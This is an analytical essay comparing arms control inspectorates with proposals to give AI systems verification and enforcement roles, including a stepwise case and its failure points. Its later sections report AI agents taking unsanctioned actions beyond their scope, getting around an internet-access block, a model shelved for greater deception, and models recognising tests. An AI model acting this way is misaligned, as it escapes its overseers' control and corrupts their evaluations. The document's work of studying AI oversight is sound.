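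The argument is persuasive about why governments refuse particular inspections, but the claim that an agreement would always follow without the trade-off is too strong. In the model, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it, so hard bargaining over terms cannot prevent a good deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both governments must first be open to a deal, and that each also wants the best terms it can get. Brazil and Egypt object to unequal treatment as well as to what inspectors might see. Officials can also cite security to hide another motive, so their statements are imperfect evidence of how severe the trade-off was.

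Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. The IAEA does roughly this, but the arrangement works only if the inspected state believes that no rival can obtain the inspectors' information.

### Counting what treaties contain

A team at a weekend AI safety hackathon in 2026 coded 128 arms control agreements for access (the authority to inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the work of reporting and complying). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two parties tended to have stronger inspections and heavier duties than agreements among many, which gave members more room for consultation.

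The team had only 48 hours. Its coding records whether a treaty contains a clause but not which states the clause burdens, so the NPT looks fairly mild even though its inspection duty falls only on states without nuclear weapons. Comparing treaties also cannot show how a single inspectorate's powers changed over time. The result is best treated as a possible pattern that is worth checking.

The data came from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University, which held its own two-day research sprint in April 2026. More than 20 teams took part, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. One team's paper, *Trust but Quantify* by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. It gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access, followed by whether inspections are automatic and how many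 stages of a weapon's life they cover. It gave less weight to the independence of inspectors and the use of national technical means.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran's 2015 deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. That difference is small compared with the 45 points between START I and the Seabed Treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention also scores low despite the danger of the weapons it bans. Miars and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better, especially whether both sides could demand the same from each other. That is plausible, but they did not measure political conditions. The scores also depend on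 weights the team chose, though its online tool lets users change them.

The score measures an agreement's written terms, which are a poor guide to how long inspections last. None of the four highest-scoring agreements still operates. New START's expiry in February 2026 ended the last binding transparency arrangement for American and Russian strategic forces, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*. Strong verification did not necessarily cause these endings, since START I expired on schedule and had a successor. But detailed inspection rights did not protect agreements once the governments that signed them fell out.

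*Who Watches?*, by another sprint team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), examines who does the inspecting. In agreements between two parties, the parties carried out 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. International institutions accounted for only 21% of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenging a suspected breach. Governments may prefer an outsider to handle accusations, although 13 is a small sample and having a right on paper differs from using it. According to *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the Alva Myrdal Centre's own researchers have a longer study of verification forthcoming.

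### Enforcement stayed with states

Access widened in every case in the table. Authority to make findings grew much less, and mainly at the IAEA. Its staff can now draw the broader conclusion about a whole country, but its Board still decides on non-compliance. INF and Open Skies inspectors reported to governments, which judged compliance for themselves. Outside Iraq, no inspectorate in these cases gained new authority to impose penalties.

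Enforcement sometimes grew, but governments kept control of it. Exporters could cut off supplies, and the parties to Iran's 2015 deal could restore UN sanctions without asking inspectors. Even very strong inspection rights did not bring enforcement powers. Wasil and colleagues describe how a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of another member at as little as 12 hours' notice, which that member cannot refuse, but heavier penalties still depend on the Security Council.

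Governments probably kept enforcement because they wanted to choose when to use it. An inspector's report leaves them free to protect an ally, avoid a costly embargo or wait for talks. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026, which shows how much discretion governments retain after a finding. They do sometimes act, and the United States left both the INF and Open Skies treaties while accusing Russia of breaches. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, is therefore too sweeping when it complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations.

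Iraq after 1991 is the hardest case to reconcile with this result, because inspectors there could require the government to destroy buildings and machines, and so had a real share in enforcement. But that share depended on the Security Council's embargo and threats, and the inspectors lost it when the Council's members became divided.

The inspectors' success did not bring them more authority either. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the office that guarded Saddam Hussein, which was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspections of these places could have helped it, but senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

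Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough enough inspections could have reassured Washington, and point out that American investigators managed to search Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Saddam had already lost power by then, so their search shows that such a search was physically possible but not that he could have allowed one and survived.

The closest precedent is Germany after the First World War. According to the *Review of the provisions and effectiveness of selected arms control agreements, 1812-1939*, the Treaty of Versailles was the first agreement to combine numerical arms reductions with a formal system for carrying them out, including unrestricted inspections. British and French officials thought this supervision worked. Its authority also came from the Allies' victory in the war. As the Allies withdrew their supervisors in the 1920s, British officials worried that they could no longer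 tell whether Germany was complying.

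## Proposals to give AI systems verification and enforcement roles in steps

Over the decades, governments have let inspectors see more but have kept control of penalties. Under the most detailed staged plans for AI, people would inspect the companies that develop it and the data centres they use. Ideas for making an AI system the inspector or enforcer are much less developed.

### People inspecting AI development

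Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would be built in five phases. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would first run their own tests and then share methods and results. Governments would next agree on common standards at AI summits. Monitors would then check whether companies met those standards, at first by reading what the companies published and later by confirming remotely how they used their chips. The last phase would be trial audits of data centres, which might examine only a few randomly chosen racks to check that nobody had tampered with the remote monitoring. Belfield calls inspections a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA did not agree on INFCIRC/153 until thirteen years after its founding.

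Besides checking AI, Belfield's agency would promote it, as the IAEA's Statute requires for atomic energy. A companion treaty would copy the NPT's rule on exports, so members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A reactor exporter loses leverage after delivery, but Belfield thinks chip exporters would keep theirs, because chips soon go out of date and buyers must keep buying new ones. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, whose AI programme the members would probably most want to inspect.

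Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on how inspectors could check anything at all. They divide the task in a way that resembles the IAEA's correctness and completeness. Inspectors must establish that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. States could draw on six layers of evidence:

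- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre draws
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If each of the six verification layers had an even chance of exposing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it one time in 64. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on staff who are willing to talk, so a government that frightened its engineers could defeat both. The technical layers also need much more research before they could withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear safeguards the idea that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. They also warn that some verification tools double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties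 should have to approve any enforcement action.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, has drafted a much stricter treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run, the computation that produces a model, of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of more than 10²² would need approval. Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia makes for data centres, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a secret cluster of that size would need

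10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years of perfect running to reach the banned level. It could pass 10²² in about a week, however, so the rule on chips supports the ban much better than it supports the requirement for approval.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, which would be modeled on the IAEA's Board of Governors and at first include only the United States and China. Below it, a technical body under a Director-General would have more power than the IAEA's Secretariat. It could order a pause in a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities, and in an emergency the Director-General could change the thresholds immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to give written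 approval on site for each monitored run.

The draft gives inspectors some enforcement authority from the start, but the inspectors are human and governments can overrule them. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, because they think arms control has usually developed that way. They add that a precedent shows that a measure is feasible but not that it will achieve its purpose.

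### What AI systems would do

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered how controlling software as capable as skilled humans would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. Shulman (2011) later concluded that states would gain more from AI treaties than they had from nuclear ones, but that AI treaties would be harder to verify and enforce. In both comparisons, AI is what the treaty controls.

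In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman said he thinks AI systems could help countries that distrust one another work out agreements. He calls the ability of different parties to trust an AI system's honesty "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". The parties, or experts they trust, would have to confirm this honesty for themselves. He suggests that rival groups could each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine its inner workings to see what it represents as true. If the rivals' models gave the same answer, outsiders would have a good reason to believe it.

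His main examples come from domestic politics, but the method would suit a verifier. Norland and its treaty partners could each run their own model on the same satellite images. Agreement between the models would be more persuasive than a result from one agency's software, though less so if they had all learned from the same flawed data.

Shulman also discusses armies and police forces made up mostly of machines. He says these machines should refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them to obey. He is writing about protecting a country's constitution rather than about treaties. An AI enforcer built on the same principle would have to distinguish an illegal attempt to reprogram it from a lawful decision to take away its powers.

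*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes that governments bind their own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to designated treaties. An agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach one of these treaties. Suppose Norland has accepted a limit on training runs, and an official tells an agent to split a forbidden run into several smaller ones and hide the connection between them. The agent would refuse if the treaty, properly interpreted, prohibited this.

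The main risk the article describes is an agent so loyal that it breaks a treaty whenever this helps its government, even without an order. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Human officials sometimes refuse such work, leak it to the press or fear prosecution, and software has less reason to do any of this. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. It also recommends that international law treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that the state could not blame its software.

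If the constraint worked, inspectors could intrude less, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has blocked other agreements. But Norland's partners would still have to confirm that it had installed the constraint and was not using other agents for the forbidden work. Part of the inspectors' job would therefore shift from monitoring Norland's actions to checking its software. This power also differs from enforcement against other countries, because a treaty-following agent restrains only its own government.

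The most prominent recent proposal is "Plan A", published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would move almost all advanced chips into licensed data centres, and each side's auditors could inspect the other's centres. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop.

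The plan estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If one cheat held all the untraced chips, it would need about six and a half months for a computation that a tenth of the traced chips could finish in one month. That delay is a serious handicap, but it would not rule out cheating if the cheat were patient and the other parties had agreed to go slowly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described the division of work to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would verify what those companies were doing. AI systems would do much of the research on how to make more advanced systems safe. Auditors and monitoring devices would carry out inspections, so Plan A belongs mainly with the proposals for inspecting AI development. Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something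 like it.

### Five roles and an undeclared data centre

A staged plan could give an AI inspector five roles in turn: sorting evidence, raising alerts, making provisional findings, recommending consequences, and carrying them out. This sequence shows what each increase in authority would mean, though none of the proposals above sets it out in full.

Suppose Norland has joined a treaty that requires members to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. It has declared none. Trade records show that a Norlandic furniture company bought 20,000 chips, and a satellite image shows new cooling units on the company's warehouse. The warehouse now draws 28 megawatts, which is what 20,000 chips would use at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. Norland says the company resold the chips abroad and uses the warehouse to mine cryptocurrency, which also takes a lot of power and cooling.

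| Role | What the AI system does | Human decision removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting evidence | Places the warehouse near the top of 50,000 images and records | What analysts look at first, and what they never reach |
| Raising alerts | Opens a case and asks Norland for an explanation | Whether a suspicion is strong enough to confront a government |
| Making provisional findings | Rejects the explanation and declares a breach, which stands unless a panel overturns it within 30 days | Whether the evidence amounts to a breach, at least at first |
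| Recommending consequences | Proposes a six-month halt to chip exports, which governments may accept or reject | Which responses governments consider |
| Carrying out consequences | Disables Norland's advanced chips remotely | Whether to punish Norland, and when |

In each of these roles, the system works only with records that the treaty and commercial suppliers already provide. Machine learning already sorts evidence in roughly this way at the IAEA. Letting software make provisional findings and carry out penalties would give it two powers that governments have guarded closely.

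The 30-day rule matters as much as the quality of the software, because a default rule can give an AI system's "provisional" finding nearly final force. Suppose the panel consists of governments and decides by consensus. If a finding against Norland stands unless the panel overturns it, one hostile government can keep it in place. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal relied on a similar default to bring back UN sanctions. If the finding instead lapses unless the panel confirms it, as the Director-General's emergency changes would under Scher and colleagues' draft, one friendly government can protect Norland.

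Disabling chips remotely has been proposed, although Belfield does not suggest that an AI system should control it. A small processor on each chip would need a regularly renewed digital certificate, and without one the chip would slow down or stop. A computer could withhold the certificates within seconds of a finding, whereas the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council fifteen months after finding it non-compliant in June 2025.

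A penalty can be automatic without AI. In the opening example, a shortfall of nuclear fuel above a fixed amount was enough to halt Norland's deliveries. The warehouse case is harder because someone has to judge whether Norland's explanation is true, and an AI enforcer would take over that judgement.

### The argument for going step by step

An AI verifier could examine far more evidence than human analysts, and an AI enforcer might treat allies and rivals alike, which governments often fail to do. Giving a new system all five roles at once would be reckless, so the best case for it depends on stages:

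1. **Past performance predicts later performance.** If a system does well in one role, it will probably do well in the next.
2. **Errors are visible and survivable.** People will notice the system's mistakes, and the damage will be small enough to repair.
3. **Each step can be withdrawn.** If the system does badly, governments can return it to a narrower role.
4. **Compliance can be measured.** There is a fact about whether a state broke the rules, and investigators can usually establish it, so they can score the system's answers.
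5. **There is enough time.** Governments can test the system in each role before they need it in the next.

If all five premises hold, governments can give the system more authority as its record improves, without risking much on an untested ability. This would be better than refusing it any further role, which would waste a useful tool, or granting it every role immediately, which would be an unnecessary risk.

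The premises look most secure when AI is used to sort evidence. A false alarm wastes only a few seconds of an inspector's time, and she can go back to reviewing the pictures herself. Compliance with AI treaties might even be easier to judge than compliance with nuclear ones in one respect, because AI treaties can set a numerical limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, whereas IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance.

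Withdrawing an AI system's authority needs planning, since a penalty or a new dependence on the system can outlast the decision to end its role. Plan A proposes an unusually drastic answer to a similar problem. If its deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that the countries would resume their race with no more computing power than before.

The time required depends on how often the system faces cases in which investigators later establish the truth. Suppose governments want 60 such cases before each promotion, and the treaty produces 20 a year. Each promotion would take three years, so all four would take twelve. A system that began sorting evidence in 2027 would reach the last role in 2039. That just fits the slower timetable in Plan A, but not the one in which superintelligence arrives in 2030.

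### Where governments stand

Governments have accepted far less than any of these plans would require. The first phases of Belfield's plan relied on an international network of AI safety institutes, which eleven members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, had agreed to form. The institutes test models and compare methods but do not inspect one another's countries. The plan also relied on a US executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

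The clearest official statement on using AI as a verifier came from US President Donald Trump. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The convention would be a surprising place to start, because it has no formal inspections for such a system to build on. Governments would also still have to agree on what data the system would receive and who would control it.

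The United States and China now have a forum where they could discuss verification. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

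An incident channel lets two governments warn each other, but it doesn't give them access to each other's data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and did not admit each other's missile inspectors until 1988.

IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technical means of verification. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. These requests concern human governments checking AI development, and preparing for verification is a much smaller commitment than accepting it.

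## Where the comparison between human inspectorates and AI enforcers fails

The argument for giving an AI system more authority step by step rests on premises about past performance, errors, withdrawal of authority, measurement and time. Most of these can hold for an AI verifier with a narrow job, if governments test it extensively. For an AI enforcer, the comparison fails on whether governments can take back the power they gave it. There is little precedent for this, because governments gave inspectors more access but kept the power to impose penalties for themselves.

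### What 3,000 correct answers prove

Inspectorates change slowly. IAEA inspectors use much the same methods from year to year, so a government satisfied with last year's inspections can expect similar ones this year.

Suppose an AI system has judged 3,000 cases, and investigators who later established the truth in each one found no errors. A result of zero may only reflect a small sample, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to rare faults, warns. By the same reasoning as for EURATOM's camera software, the highest error rate p that 3,000 clean cases leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give such a record a 5% chance:

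p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

The system might therefore still be wrong once in a thousand cases, or up to 50 times if it judged 50,000 images and records a year. An error that shuts down a country's data centres is far more serious than one that wastes ten seconds of an inspector's time.

A clean record of this length is also hard to get. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 cases without a mistake only about 22% of the time. Testers could use more cases and allow a few mistakes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) works through this approach for safety-related AI. Testers would need about 31,000 cases to have a 95% chance of passing that system and a 95% chance of rejecting one with a 0.1% error rate. A treaty that produced 20 resolved disputes a year would take 150 years to supply even 3,000 cases, so nearly all of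 them would have to be simulated.

The 0.1% bound also applies only to the system that was tested, and AI companies can release a new version within about a month. In May 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. The original version was about a month old and had the same name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

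A model's successor can also be worse. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). If a treaty body had promoted the older model and then upgraded automatically, the new model would have gained authority based on its predecessor's record.

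Promotion changes the task as well. While a flag leads only to a second look, Norland has little reason to fool the software. Once a flag can cost Norland its chips, it has every reason to. Suppose the system errs in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 5% of cases in which someone is trying to mislead it:

Error rate with 1% misleading cases = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

Error rate with 20% misleading cases = 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

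The same software would make about seven times as many errors in its new role. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends re-weighting test results to match the conditions a system will meet in use. That works well for conditions such as weather, whose frequencies testers can estimate, but less well here, because Norland decides how often to cheat and can invent a deception that no tester thought of.

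### Models that can recognise a test

Simulated cases are useful only if a system treats them like real ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score measures how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Of the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

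Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they act on it. The evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed one model's tendency to remark that it was being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

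Other results are more reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. It also cites work finding that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. So most models probably behave much the same either way. But a gap of 1% is ten times the error rate that 3,000 tests without an error seem to rule out. If a verifier's accuracy differed by that much between tests and real cases, its test record would be of little use for estimating errors as rare as one in a thousand.

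### Agents that exceed their authority

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity test 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the test covered seven models, and that one of them took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse.

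AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations. It carried out an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The GPT-5.5 result could be due to chance. In a set of 30 runs, for example, a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's attack rate would have about a 14% chance of carrying out no such attacks. In some runs, Astra's reasoning described an action as out of scope, and the model took it anyway. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

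These percentages come from hacking tests with safeguards removed, so they don't carry over to software that compares satellite images. They are more relevant to an AI enforcer, which would pursue a goal, such as stopping a forbidden training run, and would have to respect the limits of its authority even when they got in the way. Some of the most capable models of 2026 did not reliably respect such limits.

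### What heavy testing can repair

Governments can test AI enforcers in ways they could never test an IAEA inspector, who can't be copied and would remember earlier tests. They can freeze one version of the software, make thousands of copies, and give each copy the same case with one detail changed. They can also rerun every past case whenever someone finds a new kind of error.

Testing can even give some idea of how likely unseen problems are. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 3,000 runs, the chance would be about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if testers check it after every run and stop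 once it is low enough. The estimate still depends on test runs resembling real use.

Rapid replacement is also a choice, since a treaty could require the verifier to stay the same until governments approved a new version. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a middle course that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it may make, and any other change requires a new review. But the agency had authorised no devices based on generative AI, so this precedent covers narrower software. A frozen verifier would also fall behind if Norland could forge records with newer models.

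An AI system's track record is more informative when its task is narrow. The IAEA's software for spotting fuel casks, for example, only picks out passages of video. It has no internet connection to misuse and presumably cannot detect when it is being tested, so a long record on a fixed version is good evidence of how it will perform. The pace of change in AI therefore limits the comparison with human inspectorates but does not invalidate it. Governments would have to grant authority to one version for one task, because a general-purpose agent's record of sorting images would not show that it could be trusted to impose penalties.

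### Errors that every copy makes

A verifier's false accusations are easier to notice than its missed violations. A wrongly accused country will protest, but nobody protests when the verifier misses a secret data centre, so the error goes unrecorded. Human inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where they reported for years that declared nuclear material was in order while missing undeclared work. An AI verifier's list of known errors would probably also underrepresent missed violations relative to false accusations, unless testers regularly planted violations for it to find.

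Copies make missed violations more likely. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5% of hidden sites. If they err independently, all three miss the same site once in 8,000 cases:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

If a flaw makes an AI model miss one violation in 20, three copies of that model would all miss the same one. A flaw in how the software reads power records could also produce false accusations on the same day in every country that uses the same record format.

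AI agents can also go wrong together. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI said more than 1,000 of its agents were involved in an incident targeting Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

Governments could reduce the problem by using models from rival developers, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots. Human inspectors also share blind spots, as in Iraq, where the rules kept every inspector away from the secret buildings. Shared flaws therefore do not rule out using AI to verify, but they are a reason to keep human reviewers and other instruments in an AI-assisted inspectorate.

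### Taking power back from an enforcer

In 2021, Iran told IAEA inspectors that they could no longer visit certain places. The inspectors had no means of resisting. They could only take measurements and write reports, so any pressure on Iran had to come from governments. This weakness frustrated the Agency's supporters, but it made inspection safer to accept, because letting inspectors in did not give them the ability to shut down a country's industry.

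An AI enforcer would need that ability. If it controlled the certificates that keep Norland's chips running, it could disable the chips within seconds of a finding. Governments could later restore an older version of the software, but that would not undo what happened while the chips were off, such as a hospital losing its systems or Norland retaliating against a neighbour it blamed.

Recent incidents suggest how fast people can step in. AISI contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the runs had started three days earlier. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such responses are quick by the standards of an international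 organisation, but thousands of times slower than an automatic penalty.

A treaty could make an AI enforcer's mistakes less dangerous by making it wait three days before disabling anything, or by requiring officials from two rival governments to approve each penalty. But the more time people have to stop a penalty, and the easier it is for them to do so, the more the decision is theirs, and with a strong enough safeguard the AI would only be recommending penalties.

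Small automatic penalties are easier to defend because governments could lift them with little harm done. For example, a system might suspend new chip deliveries for a week when a declaration is missing. Such penalties could work, but the evidence would have to come from trials, because the history of inspectorates provides almost none.

Consent creates a harder problem. Any NPT member may leave on three months' notice, and inspectors depend on the host government even while it remains a member. If an AI enforcer's control over a country's chips ended when the country withdrew, the country could cheat, leave and escape the penalty. If the control continued after withdrawal, the country would have accepted a power over its industry that it could never remove, and it would have to keep trusting the software and everyone able to alter it. Only Iraq, after its defeat in the Gulf War, accepted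 anything close to this, and there the Security Council held the power.

The comparison fails for AI enforcers that can impose serious penalties. Governments could expand inspectors' rights step by step partly because they could reverse each step by refusing inspectors entry. Better test scores would not make an AI enforcer's power as easy to take back.

### Nothing to put on the scales

IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Rost argues that AI capability has no equivalent measurement. A test can show that a model can do something, but a model that fails may only need a better prompt or may be holding back. Rost adds that inspectors can take physical measurements without being as capable as what they inspect, whereas testing an advanced model may require evaluators who can follow what it does.

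This objection applies differently to inspecting AI and to using AI as the inspector. If an AI verifier checks a uranium plant, the nuclear material is as measurable as ever, but governments cannot measure the verifier so easily. If the treaty limits AI development, they may struggle to measure both the verifier and the development it checks.

Supporters of AI treaties reply that inspectors can count computation instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of power, that governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and that a run uses a definite number of arithmetic operations. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only in tests where nobody was trying to hide anything. No published study has measured how often other work would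 be mistaken for AI training based on power readings alone. Norland says this error occurred in the warehouse case.

Computation is also an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls it a warning indicator, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same computation and a finished model can gain abilities by working longer on each answer. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Three years after a treaty banned runs above 10²⁴ operations, a legal run of 1.25 × 10²³ would produce what took 10²⁴ when the ban began. By contrast, eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous now as when the IAEA's advisers chose that figure in the 1970s.

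A treaty could lower its limit regularly, much as negotiators update lists of controlled equipment. Nuclear safeguards have also worked without exact measurement of everything that matters. Krawec finds that several IAEA tools, including its collection of published sources and voluntary reporting by states, do not depend on measuring nuclear material. Ansari argues that chip monitoring should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than make it impossible.

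Capability has no unit of measurement, which limits what an AI verifier can conclude. The verifier could support the claim "this data centre performed more operations than Norland declared" much better than the claim "Norland has no dangerous model". An enforcer could act fairly on the first claim if the treaty defined the limit clearly, but it would be guessing if it acted on the second.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that inspectors could keep track of the world's ten largest data centres but would find the top thousand much harder. He thinks they might also find it very difficult to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature that was slowing its research. He compares this with Iran, where inspectors could measure uranium enrichment but could not tell whether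 the government had decided to build a bomb.

### Decades and months

The IAEA took 12 years to go from its first safeguarded reactor to its model agreement for whole countries, and another 26 to reach the Additional Protocol. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months and has grown 350 million-fold in 13 years. If governments waited 12 years before giving an AI enforcer more authority, the software would be obsolete by then.

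Some of the equipment would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began at the start of 2027, the meters would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for verifying a nuclear test ban, and argues that developing verification for AI cannot take that long.

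An AI breach might also unfold faster than a nuclear one. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which gave governments time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some important changes, although he stresses that nobody knows and that the most dangerous work may take months. If the period is that short, a Board that takes fifteen months to report a violation would be useless. The need for speed is the strongest reason to want an AI enforcer, but it also makes one dangerous, because people would have no time to correct its mistakes.

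Supporters can answer part of the objection. The long gaps between safeguards agreements arose mostly because governments did not want to go further, not because inspectors needed 26 years of practice before the Additional Protocol. The Soviet Union went from admitting private seismologists to accepting resident missile inspectors in two years. Testing AI is also quick. AISI completed its 122 runs in four days, and at that rate 3,000 runs would take a little over three months. Daley proposes short cycles of joint testing, which could begin unofficially before any treaty exists.

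Running tests in parallel does not shorten the time it takes to resolve real disputes or for governments to agree on each new role. Because time is short, stepwise expansion can only cover roles that governments can test quickly and suspend easily. For heavy penalties, governments might have to choose between giving an AI enforcer authority it has not yet earned and waiting until it is too late.

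### Examination by rivals, and keeping secrets

An AI verifier may have two advantages that no human inspectorate can match. Rival states can examine it before they accept it, and it may reveal less about what it inspects.

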